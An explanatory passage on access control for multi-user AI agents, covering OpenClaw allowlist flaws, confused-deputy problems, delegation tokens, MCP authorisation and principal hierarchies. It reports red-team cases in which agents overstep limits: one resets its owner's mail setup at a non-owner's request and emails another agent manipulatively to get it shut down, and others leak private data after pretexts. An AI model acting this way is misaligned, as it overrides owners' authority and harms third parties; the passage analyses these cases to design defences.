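Researchers and users have reported many flaws in these controls. Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that the number had reached 602 by 15 May. These totals partly reflect how much attention OpenClaw received, so they are a poor way to compare it with less popular software.

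Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 35 advisories about connections to chat platforms, the same number as in their earlier count from February. Thirteen of these arose because OpenClaw compared its allowlist with names that senders could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, the code accepted a match with either the permanent account ID or the display name. On Telegram, it accepted either the numeric ID or the username.

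The developers had deliberately allowed these matches for convenience, and one Telegram test checked that a matching username let a sender through. The fix removed the comparison with names, and the developers reversed the test so that it now passes only if an allowlist of usernames blocks the message. A repair tool looks up the usernames in existing Telegram allowlists and replaces them with numeric IDs. This keeps old installations working, but if a username had already passed to someone else, the tool would presumably record the new holder's ID.

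Developers had written each platform's connection separately, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen flaws. Later events support their diagnosis. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the same mistake on Discord in versions before 2026.5.7, even though the thirteen advisories had already included Discord. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes it on Slack. OpenClaw now disables name matching on Discord by default, and the setting that restores it has "dangerously" in its name.

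In other advisories, OpenClaw identified people correctly but allowed them to do too much. GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) describes installations that accepted messages from anyone and had no configured command owner. On channels that reserved certain commands for owners, OpenClaw treated the rule that anyone could send messages as proof that the sender was an owner, so anyone could use those commands.

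The same confusion appears in smaller forms. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* describes a command allowlist that could treat a conversation's identifier as a sender's, which authorised everyone in that conversation. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* describes an owner-only command that checked whether the sender could use commands but not whether the sender was the owner, although the code determined both separately. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reports that, until version 2026.5.4, non-owners with access to chat commands could issue codes for pairing new devices.

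Fixing such flaws makes the code follow OpenClaw's stated rules, but it does not add a rule about who can have a file deleted by asking in plain language.

### When the account and the person come apart

If someone steals Andy's Discord account and asks Doug to delete a folder, the account number still matches, so the thief gets whatever tools the rules give Andy. To reveal the theft, a check has to use something the thief does not control. For example, the owner could confirm a deletion through the gateway's own interface, which has a separate login. This would not help if the thief had also taken over Andy's computer.

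An owner who has lost an account can use the same independence. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, so Andy could log in to the machine and remove the stolen account from the list of owners. Because he could do this without convincing Doug of anything, Doug could safely refuse every offer of proof made in conversation. This works for people who control the machine themselves, but a customer who rents an agent from a company would need the company to verify who they are.

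While the dispute lasts, the agent could stop deleting things for anyone who claims to be Andy, which would limit the damage a thief could do. But if an unverified email could trigger this, any stranger could suspend the owner's control by claiming that someone had stolen his account. Holding back only irreversible actions would make a false alarm less disruptive.

The person who sends a forwarded message may not be its author. If Chris forwards a colleague's email to his agent and writes "please handle this", his account number proves that he sent the instruction, but not that the colleague wrote the forwarded text or that Chris noticed a line near the end asking for a folder to be deleted. OpenClaw applies its rules for individual senders to whoever started the turn and does not authenticate quoted or forwarded content, so those rules would treat the whole turn as Chris's.

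OpenClaw can filter out some quoted and forwarded material from people not on the allowlist, but here the filter could remove the message Chris wants handled. The agent can reasonably take his instruction as permission to answer the email. If the email also asks for a deletion, the agent should tell Chris plainly what would be deleted and ask whether he meant to allow it.

An agent can correctly identify another agent as the sender of a request without knowing which person is behind it. In Case 10 of the study, a non-owner named Negev had persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that Negev could edit. One rule created a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make it do so. Flux could have checked the sender's address and confirmed that the email came from Ash, but it would not have learned that a non-owner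 was behind the request.

If Ash writes to Flux that "Chris wants the folder deleted", the account number shows only that the message came from Ash's account. Flux needs evidence from Chris himself, such as a message from his own account or a credential that states what he has delegated to Ash. Agents can also message each other inside a single OpenClaw gateway. By default, OpenClaw lets any agent there that has tools and no sandbox read and message every other agent's sessions. These messages may not pass through Discord or email, so Flux may have no platform account to check.

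## Ownership: whose agent, whose resource, whose information

Even with proof that Chris wanted a folder deleted, Flux would still need to check whether the folder was his. Chris owns Ash, but that does not make him the owner of everything Ash can reach. An agent with access to mail and shared files handles material that belongs to or is about other people, including people who have never written to it.

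### Three claims on one email

The owner of an agent configures it and can revoke its permissions. The owner of a resource decides who may read, change or delete it. The person whom the information is about, known in privacy law as the data subject, may own neither the agent nor the resource.

When a personal assistant reads its owner's calendar, the same person often owns the agent, the resource and the information. In the mail case, Chris owned Ash and controlled its mail program and mailbox, but the password was Natalie's. Shapira and colleagues call her "the secret owner". She therefore had a claim about how Ash and Chris treated the password, but not over the mailbox, which held other people's correspondence, or the program Ash used to read it.

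When someone has a good claim of one kind, it is easy to overlook that they lack a claim of another kind. Shapira and colleagues compare Ash's behaviour with findings from behavioural ethics that people harm others more readily when they believe they are protecting a moral value. Language models may not share this tendency, but the comparison describes the mistake well. Natalie's good reason for wanting secrecy made the reset look justified, although it affected things that were not hers.

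The opposite mistake is to protect the resource but disclose the information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to give an unauthorised user access to a vault. After the user invented a pretext, the model disclosed a sensitive session ID while still saying that direct access to the vault was prohibited. Doug made a similar mistake when Aditya asked it to arrange a meeting with Andy. Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address.

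Sometimes the person whom the information concerns takes no part in the conversation. In one case, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and planted invented emails in his mailbox. In one email, Danny tells Natalie about his health and about his relationship with a man named Marcus, which he has not mentioned to his parents. Jarvis included this exchange among 18 conversations that it returned to Aditya. Danny could have given Aditya permission to read his mailbox, but that would not have meant that Marcus agreed to the disclosure. Even the researchers, who planted the emails, seem to have mistaken whom this exchange concerns, since the paper describes it as containing a secret about Natalie, although the letter in its appendix is about Danny's life.

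Surapani and colleagues put human users and data subjects in the same layer of their hierarchy of principals, because the request, data or consent of either can start or limit a task. For deletion requests it is better to separate them, because a user can tell the agent to do something, while a data subject, in that role, has grounds to object to what others do with the information. Natalie was both, so it was easy to treat her objection as an order.

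### Can a sender demand that the recipient delete her message?

Leaving the reset aside, there is a reasonable argument that Ash should have deleted the one email that Natalie wanted gone:

1. Natalie wrote the email, and the secret in it is hers.
2. Someone who sends her own secret keeps a claim over what happens to it.
3. This claim entitles her to have the recipient's copy deleted.
4. The agent that holds the copy should therefore delete it when she asks.

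Premise 1 is true here, but it would be false for many other emails. A message about a colleague's illness, for example, concerns someone other than its author. Ownership is even less clear with replies. In another planted exchange, Danny gave a shop his bank account number and social security number, and the shop answered that it was processing his request. When Jarvis passed on the shop's reply, it added Danny's details as context. A request from the shop to delete "its" messages would have affected a record that Danny might need.

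The usual objection to premise 2 is that sending a message, like posting a letter, gives the recipient a copy to keep. But having a copy does not entitle the recipient to do whatever they like with its contents, and Ash had agreed to keep the password confidential. It is doubtful that this promise bound Chris, since he had not made it and had not authorised Ash to make promises about his mailbox. The sender can still claim that Ash and Chris should not spread the password, but this is weaker than a claim to control the email.

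Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Natalie could have protected herself by changing the password. Nobody can change a medical diagnosis, so a sender who has disclosed one has a better case for deletion. However, deletion can also deprive the recipient of evidence. Someone who has emailed a threat, an admission or an agreed price may want the message deleted, while the recipient may want to keep it as proof. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have organisations erase data about them on certain grounds, but it makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. A defensible version of premise 3 would be that the sender is entitled to deletion if nothing less would protect her and the recipient has no good reason to keep the message.

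Premise 4 fails on the question of who should judge whether those conditions are met. Even if Ash had been able to delete an email, that would not have made it the right judge of what Chris needed to keep. Natalie's demand was really a matter for Chris, and Ash's job was to pass it on.

She might reply that this defeats the purpose, because she wanted to keep the secret from Chris. Ash could have told him, without repeating the password, that she wanted an email deleted, but he could then have read the email. There is no good way to prevent this once the email has arrived. An agent whose owner can read its mailbox should say so before it accepts a secret from anyone else.

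The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that Natalie could ask for the deletion and expect Chris to consider her reasons. Even if every premise were true, she would be entitled only to the deletion of one message, since none of the premises is about the mail program.

### Ways of recording who may do what

An organisation that wants software to apply such distinctions must write them as rules the software can check. The main ways of doing this differ in what the rules refer to.

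Under discretionary access control, the owner of each resource names the people who may use it. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as "support staff", and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. Attribute-based access control, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, bases decisions on attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Relationship-based access control derives permissions from recorded relationships between people and resources, such as who owns a document.

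The table gives one policy line of each kind for a shared mailbox owned by Chris, and shows how each kind could express the rule that would have mattered in the mail case.

| Kind of rule | A line of policy for the shared mailbox | "Only the owner may remove the mail setup" |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-set | Chris allows Dana to read and send | Chris grants removal to nobody else |
| Role-based | Support staff may read and send | A role for this mailbox alone, held only by Chris, carries the right of removal |
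| Attribute-based | Employees may delete messages more than a year old during office hours | The requester's account number must match the owner's number stored with the setup |
| Relationship-based | Assistants of the mailbox's owner may read it | Whoever is recorded as the setup's owner may remove it |

All four can express the rule, but some do it more naturally than others. The owner-set version holds only until Chris adds someone to the list. The role-based version is easy to get wrong. If a company creates a single "mailbox owner" role and lets its holders remove mail setups, every owner can remove everyone else's. To prevent this, the company needs a separate role for each mailbox.

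Attributes and relationships can both tie the permission to the particular resource. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, set out the relationship-based version formally. The system stores facts as triples of an object, a relation and a person, for example (mail setup, owner, Chris). Users(*o*, *r*) is the set of people who stand in relation *r* to object *o*. To decide whether person *u* has that relation, the system computes

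Check(*u*, *r*, *o*), which is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *r*).

The rule for the mail setup is then Users(mail setup, remover) = Users(mail setup, owner). Because Chris is the only recorded owner, Check(Natalie, remover, mail setup) is false, however she words her request. If Chris later hands the agent over to someone else, the administrator only needs to change the recorded owner.

Relations can also pass from one object to another, so that the owner of a mailbox gains rights over the messages in it. An organisation that accepts the argument for a sender's right to deletion could add senders explicitly:

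Users(message, deleter) = Users(mailbox, owner) ∪ Users(message, sender).

Natalie could then have the agent delete her own email, but not anyone else's, and she still could not remove the mail program. This is more precise than telling an agent to respect people's wishes about their messages.

According to Ibrahim and Li, relationship-based systems can represent roles as groups and many attribute rules as conditions attached to a relationship. OpenFGA, the open-source system they build on, evaluates these conditions when it checks a request, so a permission can depend on the time or the network. This makes relationships a good basis for an agent that deals with many people and resources. For one owner with one mailbox, a short list set by the owner is simpler and works as well.

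None of these methods records whom information is about unless someone enters it. A mail server records who sent an email and whose mailbox it is in, but not that the third paragraph is about Marcus. Rules about resources can therefore determine who may delete the email, but protecting the people mentioned in it still requires a person or model to read the text.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the people a model deals with

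If the harness has no such rules, the agent's behaviour depends on how the model treats instructions from different people. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents about how they want their models to do this.

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow the specification and "applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers, and users". In the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the levels from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users cannot override root-level rules. Guidelines are defaults that give way to context, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate does not also have to ask for swearing. Under the version of 11 April 2025, models should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with "developer- or platform-level instructions",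 OpenAI's names for the higher levels at the time.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, but the ranking has probably stayed the same. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover relationships with teenagers, requests based on false premises, and honesty about what the model can do, but not the chain of command. OpenAI also refers to other small changes without describing them.

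Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust them in that order, but users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. Other people, other agents, and material such as documents and search results are non-principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and decide what to do based on what its principals want. Claude should still consider the interests of non-principals.

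This use of "principal" is narrower than the one in computer security. An access matrix can have a row for Natalie even if every cell in it is empty, because the system can identify her and check her authority. In Anthropic's terms, someone whose instructions carry no weight is not a principal.

Both documents define people by their role in the conversation, and neither the developer or operator role nor the user role corresponds exactly to the owner of an agent. OpenClaw places Chris's instruction files in the system prompt, where they have the standing of a developer's or operator's instructions, but when he writes to Ash on Discord, he is a user. His instructions can therefore carry more or less weight depending on where he writes them.

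A ranking of speakers determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. Unlike an access rule, it doesn't determine which files each person may have the agent delete. Someone can outrank everyone else in a conversation without owning any of the files under discussion.

### A non-owner in a group chat

Natalie's position under these documents depends on whether she counts as a user. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate labels for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages under a single user label and mark the speakers in the text. They marked speakers in three ways, using "says", a colon after the name, and tags around each message.

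If a harness does the same, the model receives requests from Chris and Natalie with equal rank. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the model should then honour Natalie's request unless a higher-level instruction conflicts with it. An instruction file that never mentions deletion would not conflict with it.

Equal rank also causes difficulty when the owner and a non-owner disagree. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explains that when instructions at the same level conflict, explicit ones take precedence over implicit ones, and after that, later ones over earlier ones. The second rule works well when one person changes his mind, but in a group it would give the decision to whoever wrote last, which is close to the behaviour that Shapira and colleagues observed in their agents.

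Under Anthropic's document, Natalie could be a user, since she addresses the agent directly in a channel meant for that. She could also be another person in Chris's conversation, whose request only tells the agent what she would like. In the study, the agents' general mandate to help researchers made her look like a user. The operator can settle the question by telling Claude how to treat the people in the channel. The document also lets users have authority over different things, such as one over a project's design and another over its resources.

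Neither document applied to Ash's model, but Anthropic's is relevant to Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude.

An owner can remove much of the uncertainty with a sentence in the agent's instruction file: "Anyone in this channel may ask questions, but only Chris may order deletions or changes to software." Under both documents, this instruction would rank above anything people write in the chat. The model would then have the right rule to follow, but enforcement would be less certain than with a check in the harness.

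### Several legitimate users with unequal authority

A team may want its agent to serve everyone while giving some members more say than others. Yang and colleagues describe this as choosing an action that serves the users as well as possible within fixed limits. In symbols, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π).

*U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, given that user's private information *C*ᵢ and authority *p*ᵢ. The weight *w*ᵢ is how much this user counts, and someone other than the agent sets it. *F* is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ and an explicit policy Π. Under this policy, an action may not put one person's request ahead of a conflicting request from someone with higher authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

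If an owner's authority over deletion is only a weight, a requester can overcome it by claiming a large enough benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives Chris a weight of 0.9 and Natalie a weight of 0.1. The reset would leave Chris 2 units worse off, but Natalie claims it would leave her 20 units better off. The total is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 20 = 0.2, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent resets the mail program. If authority is instead a limit that puts the reset outside *F*, Natalie's claims make no difference.

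Neither limit in the published formulation would have ruled out the reset. Chris did not know about Natalie's request, so he had given no instruction that conflicted with it. The prompt for one of the paper's tests has the same gap, since it requires the model to carry out all instructions that do not conflict. The limit on private information covers only disclosure, and the reset disclosed nothing. The policy also needs a rule stating who may change or delete each resource.

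The paper's access-control test is a suitable model for such a rule. In the test, the agent guards a resource such as a salary database and receives a list of authorised users that does not depend on seniority. If the list covered deletion as well as reading, it would protect an owner who is absent.

Seniority is a poor substitute for ownership. To test how models resolve conflicts, Yang and colleagues assign authority by job, with chief executives at level 9 or 10, senior engineers at 4 and interns at 1. On this scale, a chief executive outranks a senior engineer who runs an agent, but her rank alone does not entitle her to have his mail setup removed. Yang and colleagues state that the hierarchy is a device for testing, and they recommend that real systems base authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the agent's decisions.

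### Two owners who disagree

Suppose Chris and Dana own a mailbox together, with equal rights. Chris asks the agent to delete an old thread, and Dana asks it to keep the thread. Each gives their preferred outcome a value of 1 and the other outcome 0, and each has a weight of ½. Deleting the thread scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Keeping it also scores ½.

The formula produces a tie, and the authority limit does not break it because neither owner has more authority. The test prompt does not cover this case either, because it only tells the model to prefer the user with higher authority. Yang and colleagues test whether models follow explicit policies, and they leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work.

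The agent could ask how strongly each owner feels. If Dana rates the harm of losing the thread five times as high as Chris rates the harm of keeping it, the agent would keep it. But this again favors whoever makes the stronger claim.

A compromise may score better than either request. For instance, the agent could move the thread to an archive that Chris does not see in his daily work. If he values this at 0.8 and Dana at 0.7, it scores 0.75. However, archiving does not help Chris if he wants the thread gone because it describes his medical treatment. The owners have equal rights over the mailbox, but this information concerns only him, so Dana has a good reason to agree to the deletion. A policy could give Chris the final decision on such messages. Without one, the agent should not decide for them.

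The owners could avoid the tie by agreeing on a rule in advance. If either of them may delete, the agent can act quickly, but Dana could lose the thread before she learns of Chris's request. If both must approve, the agent can't delete the thread until they do, and either owner can block the deletion. This can be frustrating, but it is the better default because the owners can still delete the thread later.

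This default takes some care to set up because, in the relationship-based system, Check evaluates one person at a time. If an administrator only records Chris and Dana as owners and allows owners to delete, either of them can delete alone. To require both, the rule needs a condition that the other owner has approved this particular deletion, and the system has to evaluate that condition when the agent tries to delete.

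## Acting with borrowed authority: the confused deputy and delegation

A record saying that only Chris may remove the mail setup protects it only if the system checks that record when Natalie asks Ash to remove it. Ash's credentials allow the removal no matter who requests it. Programmers met this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

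### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

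SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

Hardy finds problems with the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write to other directories, it would block customers who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have made it refuse to write to SYSX, because nobody had invented that name when they wrote the code, and the rule would also block anyone with legitimate access to SYSX who wanted output there. Refusing to write to BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.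 The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the licence, and nobody could have discovered the problem without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The customer lent the compiler the authority to write to the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it the authority to write to SYSX. The compiler needed the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. It became a confused deputy when it used Tymshare's authority to overwrite a file that the customer had no right to change.

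Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use, or "switch hats". A request to open BILL on the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, including some that had nothing to do with files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not supply one, and knowing the file's name would not help. GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible result of separating designation (saying which resource is meant) from authorisation.

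### An agent with one hat

Ash was in the same position as the compiler. Chris had given it mail credentials and a shell, and it used them for people who had neither. It could do this without mistaking Natalie for Chris, just as the compiler could use its authority for a customer without mistaking the customer for a Tymshare employee.

Two differences make an agent harder to protect. First, the customer lent the compiler some authority, but Natalie lent Ash none. Ash had only Chris's authority, so it could not have acted under hers unless the harness had obtained a separate credential for her. Second, the customer chose BILL, whereas Natalie asked for the deletion of one email and Ash came up with the reset. A check on the resources named in her first message would have missed the mail program, so the harness has to check the tool call the agent finally makes.

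Capabilities could help here. For a request about one email, the harness could give the model a reference to that email but not to the mail program. But people describe things loosely, so a person or program has to turn "the mail I sent about the budget" into a reference. If the model finds the match by searching everything Chris can reach, it is again using Chris's authority for a colleague. The search must be limited to what the colleague may use.

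Adding capabilities to an existing system is also awkward. Hardy built his own operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities, and warned that adding them to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Most agents run on ordinary operating systems and use ordinary mail services, so a check in the harness is easier to add than capabilities.

### The overlap of three sets

An agent that obeys everyone gives a colleague the use of *P*(colleague) ∪ *P*(agent), everything in either row of the access matrix. The remedy is to replace this union with an overlap and add the limits of the task:

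Allowed = *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(requester) ∩ *G*(task).

*G*(task) is the grant for the current task. Zhou and Zhang define a grant as part of a user's authority, delegated to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Setting these limits for an agent that chooses its own steps is a separate problem.

Suppose Chris set up a task in which the agent reads his project mail and updates the team's shared notes. Dana, a colleague with no rights over his mailbox, asks the agent to run the task.

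| Permission | Agent has it | Dana has it | Task includes it | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared notes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the shared notes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read Chris's project mail | yes | no | yes | no |
| Delete the shared notes | no | yes | no | no |
| Delete Chris's mail | yes | no | no | no |

The third set also matters when the owner is the requester. If Chris asks for a summary of today's mail, *P*(agent) and *P*(Chris) both include deleting it, but the task needs only reading. The agent is therefore not allowed to delete anything, even if it misreads the request.

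Each permission has to name a particular resource. Suppose Dana may delete her own mail, the agent may delete Chris's, and the task is to clear out old mail. If the rules record all three permissions as "delete mail", they overlap, and Dana can get the agent to delete Chris's messages. Naming the mailbox in each permission prevents this because the three no longer overlap.

### Booking a meeting for a stranger

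The strict overlap also blocks legitimate requests. A client who writes to Chris's agent to arrange a meeting has no permissions over his calendar, so the overlap is empty and the agent can't book anything. People want assistants partly to do things for outsiders that outsiders can't do themselves. The compiler also had a legitimate use for its extra authority, because it had to write to STAT on every customer's run and Tymshare had to protect that file from customers.

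Chris can solve this by granting the service explicitly. For example, he could let anyone who writes to the agent book a free half-hour on a weekday afternoon, which is a much narrower permission than changing the calendar. The harness would provide a booking tool that can check whether the time is free and add a meeting, but cannot move or delete anything. The client's row then contains one permission, "book a free half-hour", which the agent and the task also have. Dana's request needs a similar decision, because the updated notes may reveal what is in Chris's project mail. If he is happy for the team to see this, he can allow the update as a service without letting Dana read his mailbox.

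A narrow service can still have unwanted effects. A client who tries many time slots learns when Chris is busy, and one who keeps booking can fill his week, so the service needs a limit on attempts and bookings. Chris also has to think of useful services in advance, and the agent has to ask him about any request he did not foresee. That is reasonable for routine services, which are few and predictable, but it will annoy an owner who wants the agent to improvise. The delay is easier to accept for deletions, because although Chris might let clients cancel their own bookings, he has little reason to let strangers delete anything else.

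### Tokens that name the user, the agent and the scope

A service can enforce a delegation only if it can determine what was delegated and to whom. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against the common shortcut of giving an agent a person's own credentials. The service then can't reliably tell the agent from the person. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

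A delegation token can carry this information. Its contents might look like this:

`{"user": "Chris", "agent": "Ash", "service": "mail", "scope": "read project mail", "expires": "17:00"}`

The issuer signs the token so that the service can detect any change to it. Anyone who has a copy of a simple signed token can use it. NIST notes that a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can prevent many thefts from succeeding, because the sender must also prove that they have a key.

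But the token does not contain Natalie's identity. If she asks for Chris's project mail, Ash can present a valid token, and the mail service will return the messages. The token proves that Chris delegated some authority to Ash, but it doesn't show who is asking Ash to use it, which is the concern in the confused deputy problem. If an agent serves several people, the harness must either obtain a token for the requester or check the requester's permissions before using Chris's token.

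Limits should only narrow as agents pass authority on. If Chris gives Ash the grant *G*₀, Ash passes *G*₁ to Flux, and Flux passes *G*₂ to a third agent, then

*G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₀.

This is called attenuation, and Zhou and Zhang describe designs that enforce it cryptographically. One of them, CAPMAS, uses Macaroons, which are tokens that let a holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. If Flux received permission to read one folder, it could not turn this into permission to delete the folder.

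A restriction can still disappear when software translates a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient, but the credential says only that the agent may send mail. Even if the mail service checks the credential correctly, it would also let the agent send the summary to Bob. The credentials and checks must therefore allow only what the user's approved policy allows. One design Zhou and Zhang survey, SUDP, ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

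Permissions that are narrow individually can add up to more than the owner intended. If an owner wants one item and an agent gives two helpers permission to buy one each, they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. The same mistake could destroy both copies of a backup when the owner wanted only one deleted. Zhou and Zhang suggest that before each operation, the system check the shared limit and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same part.

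### Expiry and revocation

A token with an expiry time stops working even if nobody revokes it. Revocation withdraws authority earlier, but what it can prevent depends on how far the action has gone. Revoking Ash's access stops its next attempt to read the mailbox, but does not cancel a deletion request that the mail service has already accepted or recall messages that Ash has already forwarded. If a request timed out, revocation can stop Ash from trying again, but the system still has to check with the service whether the first attempt succeeded.

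If Chris and Dana have each authorised the same agent, Chris's withdrawal should not necessarily cut off Dana's access. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, VERA, that preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. For deletions, the system also needs to check that the remaining authorisation covers the resource in question, because Dana's continued trust in the agent does not give it the right to delete Chris's files.

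*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) provides the second check that queued actions need by giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. In one example, a trading agent receives authorisation for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The enforcement point rejects the order because its authorisation is out of date, although nobody edited the policy. Shajari tested the design only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The version check would suit deletions well if it happens at the last point where the system can still stop them.

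### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The account holder logs in to an authorisation server and consents to the access. The server then issues a token that limits what the application may do and for how long, and the application presents this token to the service that holds the data.

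The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, builds its authorisation on OAuth 2.1. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version on 28 July and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it, points to its authorisation server and should state which scopes, or kinds of access, the request needs.
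2. The agent's software opens a browser, and the user authorises the access.
3. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the agent's software exchanges for a token.
4. The agent's software includes the token in every further request.

The agent's software must name the tool server it wants the token for. That server must check that the token is meant for it, and may not accept or pass on any other token. Without these rules, a notes server could take a token it received from an agent and try it on the user's mail server.

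An agent may later need more access, for instance to change a file it could previously only read. The tool server then identifies the missing scope, and the agent's software requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. The user can refuse the addition, but access tends to grow during a session, whereas attenuation would reduce it.

This consent step is better than the one in the mail case because the request goes to someone who can log in to the account. Natalie could confirm the reset in a chat, but she could not have logged in as Chris. However, the specification would not have prevented the reset. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. Local programs that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from their environment. Ash used a command-line program and a shell on its own machine, so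 it did not need to request a token. Even with a web-based mail server, the exchange has no separate role for a non-owner who talks to the agent.

### Delegation as a condition checked at every action

Ibrahim and Li argue that tokens suit agents poorly because a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. Chains of delegation are also cumbersome. When a developer's coding agent hands a job to a ticketing agent, for example, the system needs several nested tokens to record who is acting for whom. Agents may also plan actions that nobody listed when the user consented.

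Their alternative stores delegation in the same graph of relationships that records who owns what. Every agent has its own identity and can act only under a user's delegation. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiring in ten seconds or holding only on secure hardware. Its scope limits the resources, so that an agent might edit proposals but not budgets. The system evaluates all this when the agent tries to act. In simplified form, an agent may exercise relation *r* over object *o* on behalf of user *u* only if

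Check(*u*, *r*, *o*) and Delegated(*u*, agent, now) and *o* ∈ Scope.

Suppose an employee lets her email agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. When the agent connects from that network, all three parts are true. If it connects from elsewhere, the condition on the delegation fails, so the policy engine treats the delegation as absent. The employee's own access doesn't change.

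An organisation can add this layer without rewriting its existing rules. Because the layer joins its conditions to those rules with "and", it can stop an agent from doing something its user may do, but cannot give the agent more access than the user has. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and with measurements of how much it slows down checks on large artificial policies. These results concern the policy engine and do not show whether owners would write sensible conditions.

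The result also depends on which user the harness enters as *u*. If it enters Natalie, Check(Natalie, remover, mail setup) is false and the engine refuses. If it enters Chris because he runs the agent, the first part is true, and a broad delegation to Ash would allow the removal. This design prevents the confused deputy problem only if the harness enters the requester as *u*.

### Where NIST's work stands

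NIST has published principles for agent identity but not yet a tested design. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026 under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers identity, security and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that includes basic questions such as how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

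In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles specifically for agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved when more is at stake. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

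Biometric Update reports that preventing the confused deputy problem takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. This is consistent with the weakness of a token that names only Chris and Ash, which Natalie could use through the agent if delegation were the only safeguard.

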